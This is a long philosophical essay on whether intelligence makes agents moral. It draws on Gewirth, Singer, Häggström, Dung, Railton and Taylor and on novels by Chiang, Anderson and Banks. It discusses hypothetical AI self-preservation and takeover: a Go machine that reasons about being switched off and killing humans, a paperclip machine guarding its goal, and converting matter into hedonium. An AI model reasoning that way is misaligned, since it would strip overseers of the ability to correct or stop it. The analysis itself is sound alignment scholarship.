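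Gewirth defends the disputed step by assuming that it is false. If other agents may take away my freedom and well-being, then it is acceptable for me to lack them, which contradicts step 3. But the "must" in step 3 may express only need. A burglar must have darkness to work, but his neighbours do not owe it to him. Gewirth answered critics by defending *prudential* rights, claims that an agent justifies by its own needs and not by the needs of the people it addresses. Such a claim gives those people no reason to comply, though, unless they already care about the agent. And if every agent makes claims of this kind, step 6 establishes only that others must claim rights from their standpoint as I do from mine. I can accept this and still act against their claims, as a chess player takes her opponent's queen while knowing that he needs it as much as she needs hers.

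Critics have mostly focused on this move from prudential to moral claims. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) addresses the less discussed question of why a prudent agent should claim what agents in general need rather than what its own projects need. A machine that makes paperclips might care more about a supply of wire than about anything Gewirth would call well-being. The paper answers that prudence, properly understood, requires agents to identify with the role of an agent in general, but someone who doubted step 4 could equally doubt that.

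Step 5 is also less secure for an enhanced agent than for an ordinary one. Gewirth argues that if I claimed rights only because I was American, or male, I would have to admit that I would otherwise have no rights, and that no agent can accept this. But Greco, in Chiang's story, thinks of his former self as a child. He might accept that he had no such rights before hormone K and claim them now because of his superior intelligence.

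*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how logicians encoded Gewirth's argument in a program that checks proofs. This helped them find and fix some minor faults, according to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). Such a program can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that a burglar who needs his liberty has a right to it.

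In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the computer scientist András Kornai hopes that a verified proof could restrain powerful machines. No machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and Kornai wants to bind machines to ethical principles in the same way. But an agent can still defy Gewirth's argument if it is willing to contradict itself. Kornai concedes that the pain of self-contradiction is fairly mild and that people live with it all the time. He also asks why a machine would recognise humans as agents who deserve protection, when humans so often disregard the principle themselves.

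Kant and Gewirth each claimed to have found the supreme moral principle that every rational agent must accept. But Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth's argument at length, holds that the two principles are incompatible. At least one of these very able philosophers must be wrong, even after years of work, so we should not assume that ability alone would make agents agree.

### Concern that spreads beyond the group

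In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer relies more on what happens when people argue than on proof. He compares reasoning to an escalator. We may start reasoning for some small practical purpose, but we cannot decide in advance where it will take us.

Someone who wants his group to accept his conduct has to offer a reason the others could accept, not just say that it benefits him. If he says he deserves a larger share of the meat because he hunted it, he has to allow the same share to anyone else who hunts. Once people are used to asking for such reasons, they can ask why the interests of outsiders should count for less, and "they are not one of us" then seems no better an answer than "it benefits me." Singer thinks evolution can explain why humans first cared about relatives and partners, but that reasoning extends this care further than evolution alone would have.

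The argument that reasoning widens moral concern faces two difficulties. First, a slaveholder who notices that he treats similar people differently can restore consistency by freeing his slaves, but he could also restore it by caring less about everybody. Second, people start justifying their conduct to others because they need one another's approval. A mind powerful enough to ignore everyone else might never have to do this, so it might have no reason to begin the reasoning that widens concern.

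Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, is a good example of a thinker whose reasoning put him at odds with his culture. In about 1785 he wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, for which English courts still sentenced people to hang. He began by asking whom it harmed, and found no harm to consenting partners. He answered the claim that it made men weak by pointing to the soldiers of ancient Greece and Rome. Others claimed that it would reduce the population, and he replied that if this were a reason to burn such men alive, monks deserved to be roasted over a slow fire. That left disgust, which Bentham did not think entitled anyone to punish. He never published the essay, and it first appeared in print in 1978.

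Kant, who reasoned at least as well, told his students in the same decade that sex between men degrades people below the level of animals, so great intelligence is evidently compatible with either answer.

There is also a worry about calling Bentham's view progress. By the standard of his culture it was depraved, and by the standard of most Western countries today it is obviously right, but people in any period will tend to see the past as an approach to their own opinions. Suppose that a society's values shift one step left or right in each generation, purely at random. Its values a given number of generations ago will typically differ from today's by the square root of that number:

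| Generations before the present | Typical distance from present values |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3 steps |
| 4 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 step |

Even if nothing had been guiding their ancestors, people today would see them as having come steadily closer to the truth. They would also remember the dissenters who happened to anticipate today's views and forget the equally clever ones who dissented in other directions.

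A partial answer is that some changes correct what anyone would count as a mistake. A reader who detests Bentham's conclusion can still check whether Greek soldiers were weak. If a society gives up a prohibition because the factual claims behind it were false, that is better evidence of improvement than our approval of the result. But Hume could accept all of this. Bentham cared about pleasure and pain both before and after he wrote the essay. Reasoning changed which acts he thought the law should punish, but it is much less clear that it changed anything he wanted for its own sake.

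### Moral truth and the motive to act on it

If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, an agent that is good at discovering truths might discover those too. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists three conditions that would have to hold for this to make a superintelligence moral. Moral realism must be correct, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truths, and a strong form of motivational internalism must be correct, so that an agent that knows the moral truth will act on it. Häggström, who is sceptical, calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

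These assumptions are not unusual. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites figures from David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. The figures are for specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
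|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because respondents could choose more than one answer.)

Häggström's argument needs both views, and these figures do not show how many people hold both. From these figures alone, the share could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so it is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can override the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its other motives might outweigh its moral one.

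Dung is willing to assume the strong version because he thinks the conclusion still doesn't follow. His argument uses *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but feel no motive to follow it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends sound moral advice, yet feels no inclination to do what she says she ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but he denies that she really judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, or perhaps she lacks the concept.

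The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement. It does not imply that the machine would have spared anyone, because internalism restricts what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what an agent will do.

A realist could reply that if there are knowable moral facts, this machine, which never sincerely judges killing to be wrong, is ignorant of one of them, and superintelligent agents are not supposed to be ignorant. I think this is the best reply available, to the extent that "knowing" a moral fact involves more than having the information. But Dung disqualifies the professor's judgements because they do not move her, which has nothing to do with how intelligent she is. She could read every book on ethics and pass every exam without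 coming any closer to caring. The realist would have to show that some further kind of understanding produces the motive, and the survey gives no reason to think that metaethicists agree about that.

Even if the Tall Order held, humans might not welcome the result. Häggström considers what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only the balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so it would turn our atoms into hedonium too. Nearly every human culture would consider this a catastrophe, even though it would be ideal by the true morality. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe becomes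 hedonium and the Milky Way is left for us.

### Intelligence wide enough to question its goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that skill at finding means could serve any goal, and that an agent with only that skill could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly. But they argue that an agent would need a wider kind of intelligence to threaten humanity's existence, and that an agent with this wider intelligence could also question its goals.

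An ordinary chess program plays brilliantly but has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, that it needs electricity, and that people might interfere. It would have to consider the situation beyond the game, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win the war. Humans can take a still wider view. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

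Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. People who fear such machines suppose it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They apparently do not suppose it could think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the machine the first thought but not the second.

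Häggström replies that a machine that cares only about winning at Go could entertain the thought that something else is more important, but would not necessarily accept it. The machine could also entertain the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe this, because it is false. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then it is also false that anything is more important than winning. If "important" means something else, such as what the Ten Commandments require, the machine may agree that killing everyone would violate them and proceed anyway, since it does not care about them.

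Häggström also doesn't expect reflection to change the machine's goal, because of goal-content integrity: a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would usually make fewer of them if it switched to preserving ecosystems. He does describe an exception. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promise a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

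The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admitted that this reply was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Dung puts the objection to Müller and Cannon more simply, by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. A superintelligence could be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, yet have no wish to do it. It could also be able to reconsider its goals but never want to.

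This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the Go machine has a reason to think about its power supply, which it needs to win, and no comparable reason to ask whether winning is worthwhile. But Müller and Cannon can still point out that humans ask such questions and sometimes change their lives because of them. Dung offers two possible explanations. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This seems weak, since a hunger striker may still want food but wants something else more. The other is that intelligence and goals are connected in humans but not in machines, whose goals may come from a separate part of their training.

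Häggström suggests that we revise our goals because we don't know clearly what they are. He thinks the closest human equivalent to the paperclip machine's dedication is that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose. The comparison helps Müller and Cannon more than he intends, because hardly anyone believes the addict thinks more clearly than other people. They observe that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict. Greater intelligence may help an agent with several imprecise goals decide which matter more, but an agent with one exact goal never has to make that decision. Whether intelligence leads an agent to question its goals may therefore depend on how many it starts with.

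### Learning about people and learning to care

*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) begins with how humans become intelligent. Railton explores the idea that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally have a common origin, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. If morality were instead a set of rules added to a finished mind, someone could leave it out without making the mind less able.

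Babies depend on other people more than on anything else around them, so they have to learn to predict what people will do. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from their behaviour. They also have to trust people before they have evidence that they deserve it, since a baby who waited for proof would never find out whom to trust. Crawling and toddling infants will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, with no promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist rules from adults in authority if the rules seem unfair or unduly harmful.

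A two-year-old child solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds can join others in a shared task and divide what they gain, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. Railton argues that language, culture and most of our knowledge grew out of this willingness to cooperate, and concludes that what we call an individual's intelligence is largely social.

Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths have serious trouble with attention and self-control and are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. This contradicts their popular image as controlled masterminds. Machiavellian people are a harder case for his argument because some are intelligent and do well for years by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of people who share what they know is much easier than building one, and that no known human community consists mainly of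 Machiavellians.

Railton's classroom polls suggest that moral judgement relies on our general understanding of people. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of his students say you should not beckon. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will misread the signal, step on to the track and die. In this case, 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving. Railton infers that they ask themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, though he calls these informal polls only suggestive.

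Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation applies here too. A con artist needs to understand what his victims feel, and he understands it better because he has no scruples to distract him. But the toddlers in Railton's examples actually help others, so those examples involve motivation as well as understanding. Humans seem to start caring about other people as they learn about them, but it is harder to say whether the two must happen together. A machine could learn from what cooperative people have written, without ever having been small and dependent itself.

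An agent may also cooperate only as far as it needs to. Railton acknowledges that children come to favour their own group as they grow more socially skilled, although he thinks shared activities can counteract this. He expects superintelligent machines to see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines grow up among us. That is plausible while humans have something to offer, but an agent far more capable than everyone else may not need partners.

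### How strong a tendency

None of these arguments shows that an intelligent agent must have good ends, and Railton does not claim this. They better support the claim that intelligence makes good ends more likely, at least for some agents. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, argues for a claim of this kind despite its title. Its argument is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are moral truths, and that because moral beliefs influence what agents aim at, superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

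One commenter objected that each step of the argument gives only the direction of an effect, not its size, so the "probably" in its conclusion does not follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of discovering the moral truth, a 70 per cent chance of being motivated by it if it does, and a 70 per cent chance that this motive then prevails over its others. The chance that it acts morally by this route is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, even though each step is likely.

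Whether greater intelligence improves values probably also depends on the kind of agent. An enhanced human would start with conflicting goals, some sort of conscience and a childhood spent depending on others. These would give the person reasons to reflect on their values and moral experience to draw on. A machine with one exact goal and no need for anyone's approval would have neither. Greater intelligence could therefore improve most people's values but not those of some machines.

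Häggström, drawing on comments from Armstrong, pictures every possible goal as a point in a space, and an agent's goal as something that may move through that space as the agent reflects. The goal could end up almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always ends at the one true morality if the Tall Order holds. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of end points, each of which draws in the agents that start near it. Reflection would then improve agents that started near the right end point and might make others steadily worse.

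Another commenter on the online essay argued that if moral realism is true but our own moral beliefs are badly mistaken, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. Bentham's neighbours would have taken his essay as proof that cleverness had corrupted him, and people living alongside a much greater mind might be no better at telling whether its values had improved.

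## Stories of enhanced minds with opposed ends or wider concerns

A fiction writer can raise two characters' intelligence far beyond the human range by the same means and show whether they come to want the same things. No experimenter could do this with real people, but the fiction writer also decides the result. Readers can still examine the reasoning, including what the author holds fixed, what the author varies, and whether the outcome follows from those choices or from some further assumption about people.

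### Two patients and one drug

In Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), the two characters Greco and Reynolds are alike in almost everything except what they want. Both come out of deep comas, take hormone K, then steal another dose and disappear. Reynolds has his third injection only fifteen days before Greco has his, according to *La historia de tu vida*, the Spanish edition of the collection containing the story.

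They use their intelligence very differently. Greco works out how engineers could generate gravitational fields, but doesn't build the device, partly because it would teach him nothing new. From scattered CIA files, he deduces that the agency's director let terrorists bomb the Washington subway so that Congress would approve extreme measures against them. He sends the director a list of the incriminating memos and offers to keep quiet if the CIA leaves him alone. Reynolds wants to save the world from itself, and has been studying microbes that break down toxic waste, practical nuclear fusion, and ways to spread subliminal information through a society.

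The two men do not seem to disagree about any facts. When they meet, Reynolds sums up a breakthrough in sociology in five words. Greco has already reached a similar conclusion on his own, and explains in seven words how his version differs and what follows from the difference. Their beliefs about the world have converged but their ends have not, as Hume would have predicted.

### Why neither persuades the other

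Greco decides in the taxi to Reynolds's apartment that neither will convince the other, but they still argue a little. Reynolds plans to create worldwide prosperity through a network of influence. He will have to raise the intelligence of some of his helpers, and a few of them will become a threat to him. Greco asks why he would take that risk for the sake of ordinary people. Reynolds answers that Greco's indifference would be justified if Greco were fully enlightened, because his concerns would then no longer overlap with those of ordinary people. But as long as the two of them can still understand ordinary people's affairs, Reynolds says, they cannot ignore them.

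Greco then asks whether Reynolds isn't attracted by the beauty that an enlightened mind could see. Reynolds replies that such a mind would need an artificial brain, and he has no reason to wait for the industries that could build one. He can already find the best solution to any human problem and lacks only the time to carry it out. Reynolds treats intelligence as a means, so at some point he has enough of it, while Greco wants it for its own sake and will never have enough.

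Each reply depends on something that only the speaker cares about. Greco understands that Reynolds feels obliged to help people, just as Dung's professor of ethics understands obligations that do not motivate her. To persuade Greco, Reynolds would need an argument that starts from Greco's love of patterns and ends with concern for humanity. He could have said that human society is the richest pattern available, but Greco has already looked at it and found it dull.

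Even if Greco and Reynolds cannot agree, it is less clear why they have to fight. *Ted Chiang's Understand*, an episode of the podcast Do You Even Lit?, asks whether superintelligent beings would have to annihilate each other instead of cooperating. Both men regret the lost chance to work together, which they know would achieve far more than either could alone. Suppose a fight gives each man an even chance of getting everything he wants, scored as 1, or dying, scored as 0. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to each of them. If Greco agreed to postpone his artificial brain until Reynolds had finished saving the world, and each man valued that arrangement at 0.7, both should prefer it to fighting.

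Chiang gives some reasons why they don't make such a bargain. Greco's new technology would alarm governments and the public, and their reactions would disrupt Reynolds's plans. Reynolds also refuses to let an enhanced person work purely for himself. Neither character says so, but they would also have little reason to trust each other's promises. Each has hidden part of his mind from the other, and Greco can rewrite much of his own personality, as Reynolds presumably can. So the story makes a better case that intelligent agents can keep opposed ends than that they must kill each other over them.

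Greco attacks first. He pushes Reynolds's blood pressure towards a level that would cause a stroke, to distract him from a second attack that suppresses activity in his brain. Greco hopes to reduce Reynolds to ordinary intelligence and then extract what he knows by hypnosis, but Reynolds recovers. Reynolds then says the word "Understand", which sets off a chain of memories that he has been planting in Greco's mind, including a patterned shirt in a supermarket three days earlier and the strange music playing in the apartment. Each memory is harmless by itself, but Greco can't stop himself from combining them into a thought that destroys the mind that thinks it.

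As he dies, Greco admits that Reynolds is more perceptive, and that pragmatism is more useful to a saviour than a love of beauty. But Reynolds's victory does not show that his ends are better. He had a head start, and while Greco was examining his own mind, Reynolds's interest in humanity led him to learn how to influence people, including how to kill a man with a word.

### Whether the drug changed them

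Greco and Reynolds count against strict convergence only if two such people could exist. Chiang stipulates that they do, so his story won't persuade someone who thinks such a pair is impossible. The story is more useful on whether intelligence changes the goals a person already has, though its evidence is lopsided.

Greco was already a solitary student who wanted to learn more than he had time for, so it is easy to see the later Greco as the same man with fewer obstacles. But Chiang says almost nothing about Reynolds's earlier life except that he comes from Phoenix, and the story leaves at least three histories open. He may always have cared about humanity, in which case the drug magnified who he already was. He may have been selfish until greater understanding widened his concern, as the improvement view would predict. Or his values may have shifted for no good reason and happened to become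 benevolent.

The reviewer at David's Book World thinks that intelligence turns Greco from quite a sympathetic character into something barely human that cares only about knowledge and beauty. This view is compatible with the idea that the drug magnified him. Most people have many wants, which hold each other in check. A student who loves mathematics still stops working to see her friends. If a drug greatly strengthens one want and makes the others seem childish, the person may become unrecognisable without gaining a new goal. On this reading, Greco's old attachments fade gradually. When the CIA brings charges against his former girlfriend, Connie Perritt, to lure him out of hiding, he acts to get the charges dropped, though he also wants the agency to stop distracting him. After the fourth injection, he plans to win the support of company presidents by making their bodies reward them for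 agreeing with him.

The fourth injection also provides a harder test of the improvement view. Greco can now see the motive behind each of his decisions and how his childhood shaped his drives towards sex, aggression and survival. He can alter most of what people would call his personality. If reflection tends to correct people's goals, it should correct his, since no human being has ever been able to reflect so thoroughly. Yet he never asks whether he should want something other than ever larger patterns. He uses his new control to pursue them, as Bostrom would expect of an agent that protects its final goals.

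Two details leave room for a different conclusion. Greco wonders whether complete enlightenment would reveal an innate knowledge of morality, so even he does not consider the matter settled. A moral realist can say that both men were still too ignorant. Greco also thinks about *ren*, a Confucian virtue often translated as benevolence, which people can develop only through contact with others. He admits that without equals to talk to, he is a fraction of the person he could be. He regrets nothing, but his admission supports Railton's suggestion that people learn to care about others partly by living with them. Greco also withdrew from society after the treatment, while Reynolds studied it closely, so their ends might differ because of how they spent those months and not only because of who they were before.

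### Whether Reynolds is safe

SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, presents the two men as opposites, with Greco selfish and Reynolds devoted to saving the world. This describes their aims fairly, but it does not mean that the world is safe with Reynolds.

Reynolds has already tested the destructive command on a drug dealer and hidden the evidence with a blow to the man's temple. His plan will require more deaths, both of ordinary people who get in the way and of enhanced helpers who are tempted to seek greater powers. He can rebuild the minds of those he destroys, leaving them brilliant at certain tasks but with limited intentions and little ability to change themselves. When Greco remarks that he will have to kill many more times, Reynolds is plainly sorry and says he never claimed to be a saint.

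Nearly any modern society would consider Reynolds a murderer who intends to rule without anyone's consent. Measured only by human welfare, he might still be the best thing that ever happened to us, if his judgement is as good as he thinks. Greco believes it is. The *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* quote him as saying, "Normals might think him a tyrant, because they mistake him for one of them". Greco adds that ordinary ideas of greed and ambition don't apply to an enhanced mind.

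Greco's tribute is generous, given that Reynolds is about to kill him, but the story gives reasons to doubt it. Greco has an enhanced mind and is consumed by ambition for a greater one. Reynolds expects his own helpers to feel the same temptation, and plans to kill them for it. He may be an exception, but ordinary people would have to take his word for it, and he is an expert in making people believe things.

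Being right nearly always would not be enough either. If someone made decisions affecting everybody and got one in a thousand disastrously wrong, the chance of making a thousand without a disaster would be about 37 per cent. Human institutions deal with fallible leaders by letting other people object to them and, if necessary, replace them. Reynolds's methods remove the people who could do this. His aim also has no obvious stopping point. In his last thoughts, Greco wonders what Reynolds will do once he has saved the world. Reynolds will probably have to keep it saved, which could mean stopping anyone who might undo his work.

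The *notes* ask which man is the villain, and suggest that current ethics may be unable to assess such beings at all. The reviewer at David's Book World similarly finds neither man's moral framework particularly good, but adds that this judgment comes from human morality. But if human morality cannot assess Reynolds, humans have no grounds for trusting him either. Greco would ignore them until they had something he needed, while Reynolds cares about them and so has a reason to interfere in their lives permanently.

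### When everyone becomes more intelligent

Greco observes that if he and Reynolds belonged to a society of enhanced minds, they would deal with each other quite differently. In *Brain Wave* (1954), Poul Anderson imagines such a society. The Earth moves out of a region of space where a force field has slowed nerve cells for millions of years. Within days, every creature with a brain becomes far more intelligent, starting with a rabbit that works out how to open a trap.

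The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* entry lists the novel among stories that begin with an animal or a person of low intelligence, so that their increased intelligence is not hopelessly beyond the reader's. Anderson's main example is Archie Brock, a farmhand with a mental disability. When Brock's employer and the other workers leave, he keeps the farm going with the help of unusually clever animals.

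Anderson makes people think better but gives them no new desires, and much of the disorder that follows comes from desires they already had. Society had depended on people who did not think too hard about what they were doing. Now workers walk away from jobs that bore them, and people in cities struggle to get food. Some people join violent new cults. Sheila Corinth, a physicist's wife, can't bear what she now understands about her life, and gives herself electric shocks to get her old mind back. Conspirators try to restore the field around the whole planet, but others stop them.

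The novel nevertheless ends hopefully. Most of the enhanced humans prepare to go to the stars and leave the Earth to Brock, people like him and the animals. They have found that other intelligent species are less able than they are, and they intend to help these species discreetly without ruling them. By most human standards, this is a wider concern than people had before the change.

How much of this improvement is due to intelligence is debatable. Because everyone rises at once, nobody gains the overwhelming advantage that Reynolds has over the public, and anyone who tried to seize power would face millions of equally clever opponents. The enhanced humans also have starships, so they lose much less by giving up the Earth than we would. Anderson has changed people's opportunities along with their minds, and people who were no kinder than before might behave better simply because they had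 more to share and less chance of dominating each other. Their treatment of the weaker species is better evidence of a change in values, because they do have an overwhelming advantage over those species. But Anderson tells us only what they intend to do, so we don't know how they act over the following thousand years.

In John Brunner's *The Stone That Never Came Down* (1973), a self-replicating synthetic agent called VC, or "Viral Coefficient", raises intelligence by a narrower method. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it improves how people's memories are organised and makes them less able to ignore unwelcome issues. These changes transform the world and narrowly prevent a third world war.

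Better-organised memory is an increase in intelligence even in Bostrom's narrow sense, since it helps people predict and plan. Losing the ability to ignore things is a different change. A factory manager might know that his waste goes into a river and have seen letters from families downstream, but avoid thinking about the two together. Under Brunner's agent, he would make the connection and be unable to put it out of his mind. Nobody would have to teach him to care about the families, because he already cares a little, which is why he avoided the subject.

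Brunner's mechanism therefore depends on most people having decent motives and acting badly because they look away. A manager who enjoyed poisoning his neighbours would have no unwelcome facts to avoid, and a clearer view of their suffering would please him. Brunner's agent would also have no effect on Greco, who has nearly perfect recall and, after the fourth injection, no subconscious in which to hide anything. Even before that injection, when he discovered that the CIA's director had let a bomb go off in a crowded city, he found the affair uninteresting.

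Ordinary motives could also lead to harm. Someone who could not ignore unwelcome facts might dwell on every old injury, and a general who could not stop thinking about the enemy's missiles might strike first. Whether attention leads to peace depends on which facts people had been ignoring and what they feel when they face them. In Clifford Simak's *Way Station* (1963), described in the same encyclopedia entry, aliens could prevent a world war by the opposite method, lowering human intelligence until nobody could operate the more complex weapons. This would work whatever people's motives were, because it takes away their capability, while Brunner's remedy increases their capability and relies on their consciences.

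### The kindness of the Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, concern minds that are superhuman from the start. The Culture is an interstellar society of humans and machines with no money and no shortages. *Minds*, artificial intelligences so far beyond humans that they could easily do without them, run its ships and artificial worlds. They still look after billions of people, joke with them, and mostly let them do as they like.

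In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks explains the Minds' kindness by their design and upbringing, rather than as a natural result of their power, as the improvement view would. He writes that a civilisation would design its AIs to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to enjoy their own existence. Such Minds have something to gain from staying among other living things. They also develop within a society that already has firm views about how to treat people, and older Minds help to create new Minds.

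*Excession* (1996) supports this explanation, because its Minds behave very differently from each other. One ship breaks a strong Culture taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission, and the other ships despise it and give it an obscene nickname. A group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel alien species, the Affront, into starting a war so that the Culture will have an excuse to reform it. Other Minds suspect the plot and investigate. If intelligence were enough to make Minds good, they would not need to enforce taboos or investigate each other.

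Banks also mentions, apparently in *Look to Windward* (2000), that civilisations that have tried to build an AI free of any culture's bias find that it *Sublimes* at once, leaving the material universe for another kind of existence. In Banks's universe, then, intelligence by itself leads an AI to leave, not to be kind or to turn everything into paperclips. The Minds stay and care for humans because their makers gave them a reason to.

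The remark supports the independence view less than it seems to. If every unbiased AI does the same thing, then intelligence does favour a particular end, though not a moral one. It is also hard to see what an unbiased AI could be, since an agent with no preferences would have no more reason to leave than to stay. These AIs must want something, perhaps to learn as much as possible, and Banks does not explain where they got this desire if their makers left them none. Because all the indifferent AIs have left, an observer would find only superintelligences that took an interest in the world, and might wrongly conclude that intelligence causes such an interest.

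The Minds can do great harm despite their kindness. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture has secretly interfered in Chelgrian politics, hoping to weaken an unjust caste system, but has caused a civil war that killed billions. The Minds were cleverer than Reynolds and probably kinder, yet they made a mistake so large that only very powerful agents could have made it. But there are a great many Minds, able to understand and oppose what the others are doing, whereas Reynolds killed his only equal.

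## The case that intelligence changes values without making them moral

After enhancement, Greco wants to see patterns and Reynolds wants to help people, goals that an ordinary reader can still recognise. On the drift view, a goal may not remain recognisable after so much learning. An agent's goal depends on the concepts it uses to describe what it wants, and learning can revise those concepts or show that they refer to nothing.

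### When the object of a goal disappears

Suppose a man wants above all to honour the spirits of his ancestors. He leaves rice at the family shrine, tells his children about their great-grandparents, and refuses to sell the field that contains the graves. After years of study he comes to believe there are no spirits.

If his goal was exactly what he always took it to be, nothing he does can now advance it, and it will stop affecting his decisions. More probably, he will decide that he cares about something close to it. There are several candidates, and they lead to different conduct:

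| What he now wants | Leave rice at the shrine? | Sell the field to pay for a grandchild's schooling? |
|---|---|---|
| That people remember the dead | Only if it reminds someone of them | No |
| That the family they founded should flourish | No | Yes |
| To feel reverence himself | Yes | No |

He cannot use his old goal to choose among these. While he believed in spirits, he thought everything he did for the dead pleased them, so he never had to decide which part mattered.

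Hume would compare this to longing for a fruit and losing the desire on learning that it tastes bad. But that longing rests on a more basic desire for pleasure, which remains. A defender of the independence view can say that the man also had a more basic desire all along and only discovered it through study. He may have, but if nothing in his earlier thoughts or conduct favoured remembrance over the family's prosperity, there was no such desire to discover, and what he learned helped create the new goal.

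A machine could face the same difficulty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then works out that there is no heaven. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem. Programmers define an agent's goal in terms of its first *ontology*, its account of what exists. If the agent replaces that ontology, it cannot evaluate outcomes in the new one until it translates the goal. Some translations are easy, as when an agent that cares about temperature learns that temperature depends on the movement of atoms and starts caring about that movement. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, because the range of possible perceptions stays the same.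 But convincing appearances would then satisfy the agent.

Jessica Taylor, discussing her post *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that most translations can be as neat as the one for temperature. Ideally, a new theory would agree with the old one and add detail, but relativity does not fit Newton's physics this way, so matching the two involves some distortion. A commenter replied that there might be a general method for translating goals between any two ontologies, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence against it. Taylor answered that one could look for the translation with the least distortion, but that choosing how to measure distortion seems to be a matter of preference, which rationality does not settle. The man in the example could choose the new goal "closest" to the old one, but he would first have to decide whether remembrance is closer to honouring spirits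 than prosperity is.

### Values that change without converging

Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but that different agents need not end up with the same ones. She also argues that we can't generally divide an agent into beliefs that improve and values that stay the same. Her *obliqueness thesis* is that two other theses are both false. One is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working towards the goal. The other is what she calls the *diagonality thesis*, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

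Her clearest argument concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can keep offering swaps until that person runs out of money. Highly intelligent agents will tend to get rid of such circular preferences, so these become rarer as intelligence rises. But reversing any one of the three preferences would break the circle, so greater intelligence gives the person a reason to change without determining which preference changes.

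Another argument concerns how long a program one would need to describe an agent. If intelligence and goals were fully separate, the length would be roughly

length of agent = length of intelligence + length of goal

But a goal takes less extra code if it reuses concepts the agent already needs for thinking. If a process halves a program's probability for each extra bit, saving ten bits makes the agent 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as one whose goal needs the full length. Taylor suggests that paperclips may be a natural thing to want at around the human level of intelligence, but increasingly unnatural for a mind that thinks in more fundamental terms.

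She also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Imagine two villagers deciding whether to leave an offering:

| | Chance that spirits exist | Gain if they do | Loss if they do not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First villager | 1/4 | 8 | 1 | (1/4 × 8) − (3/4 × 1) = 1.25 |
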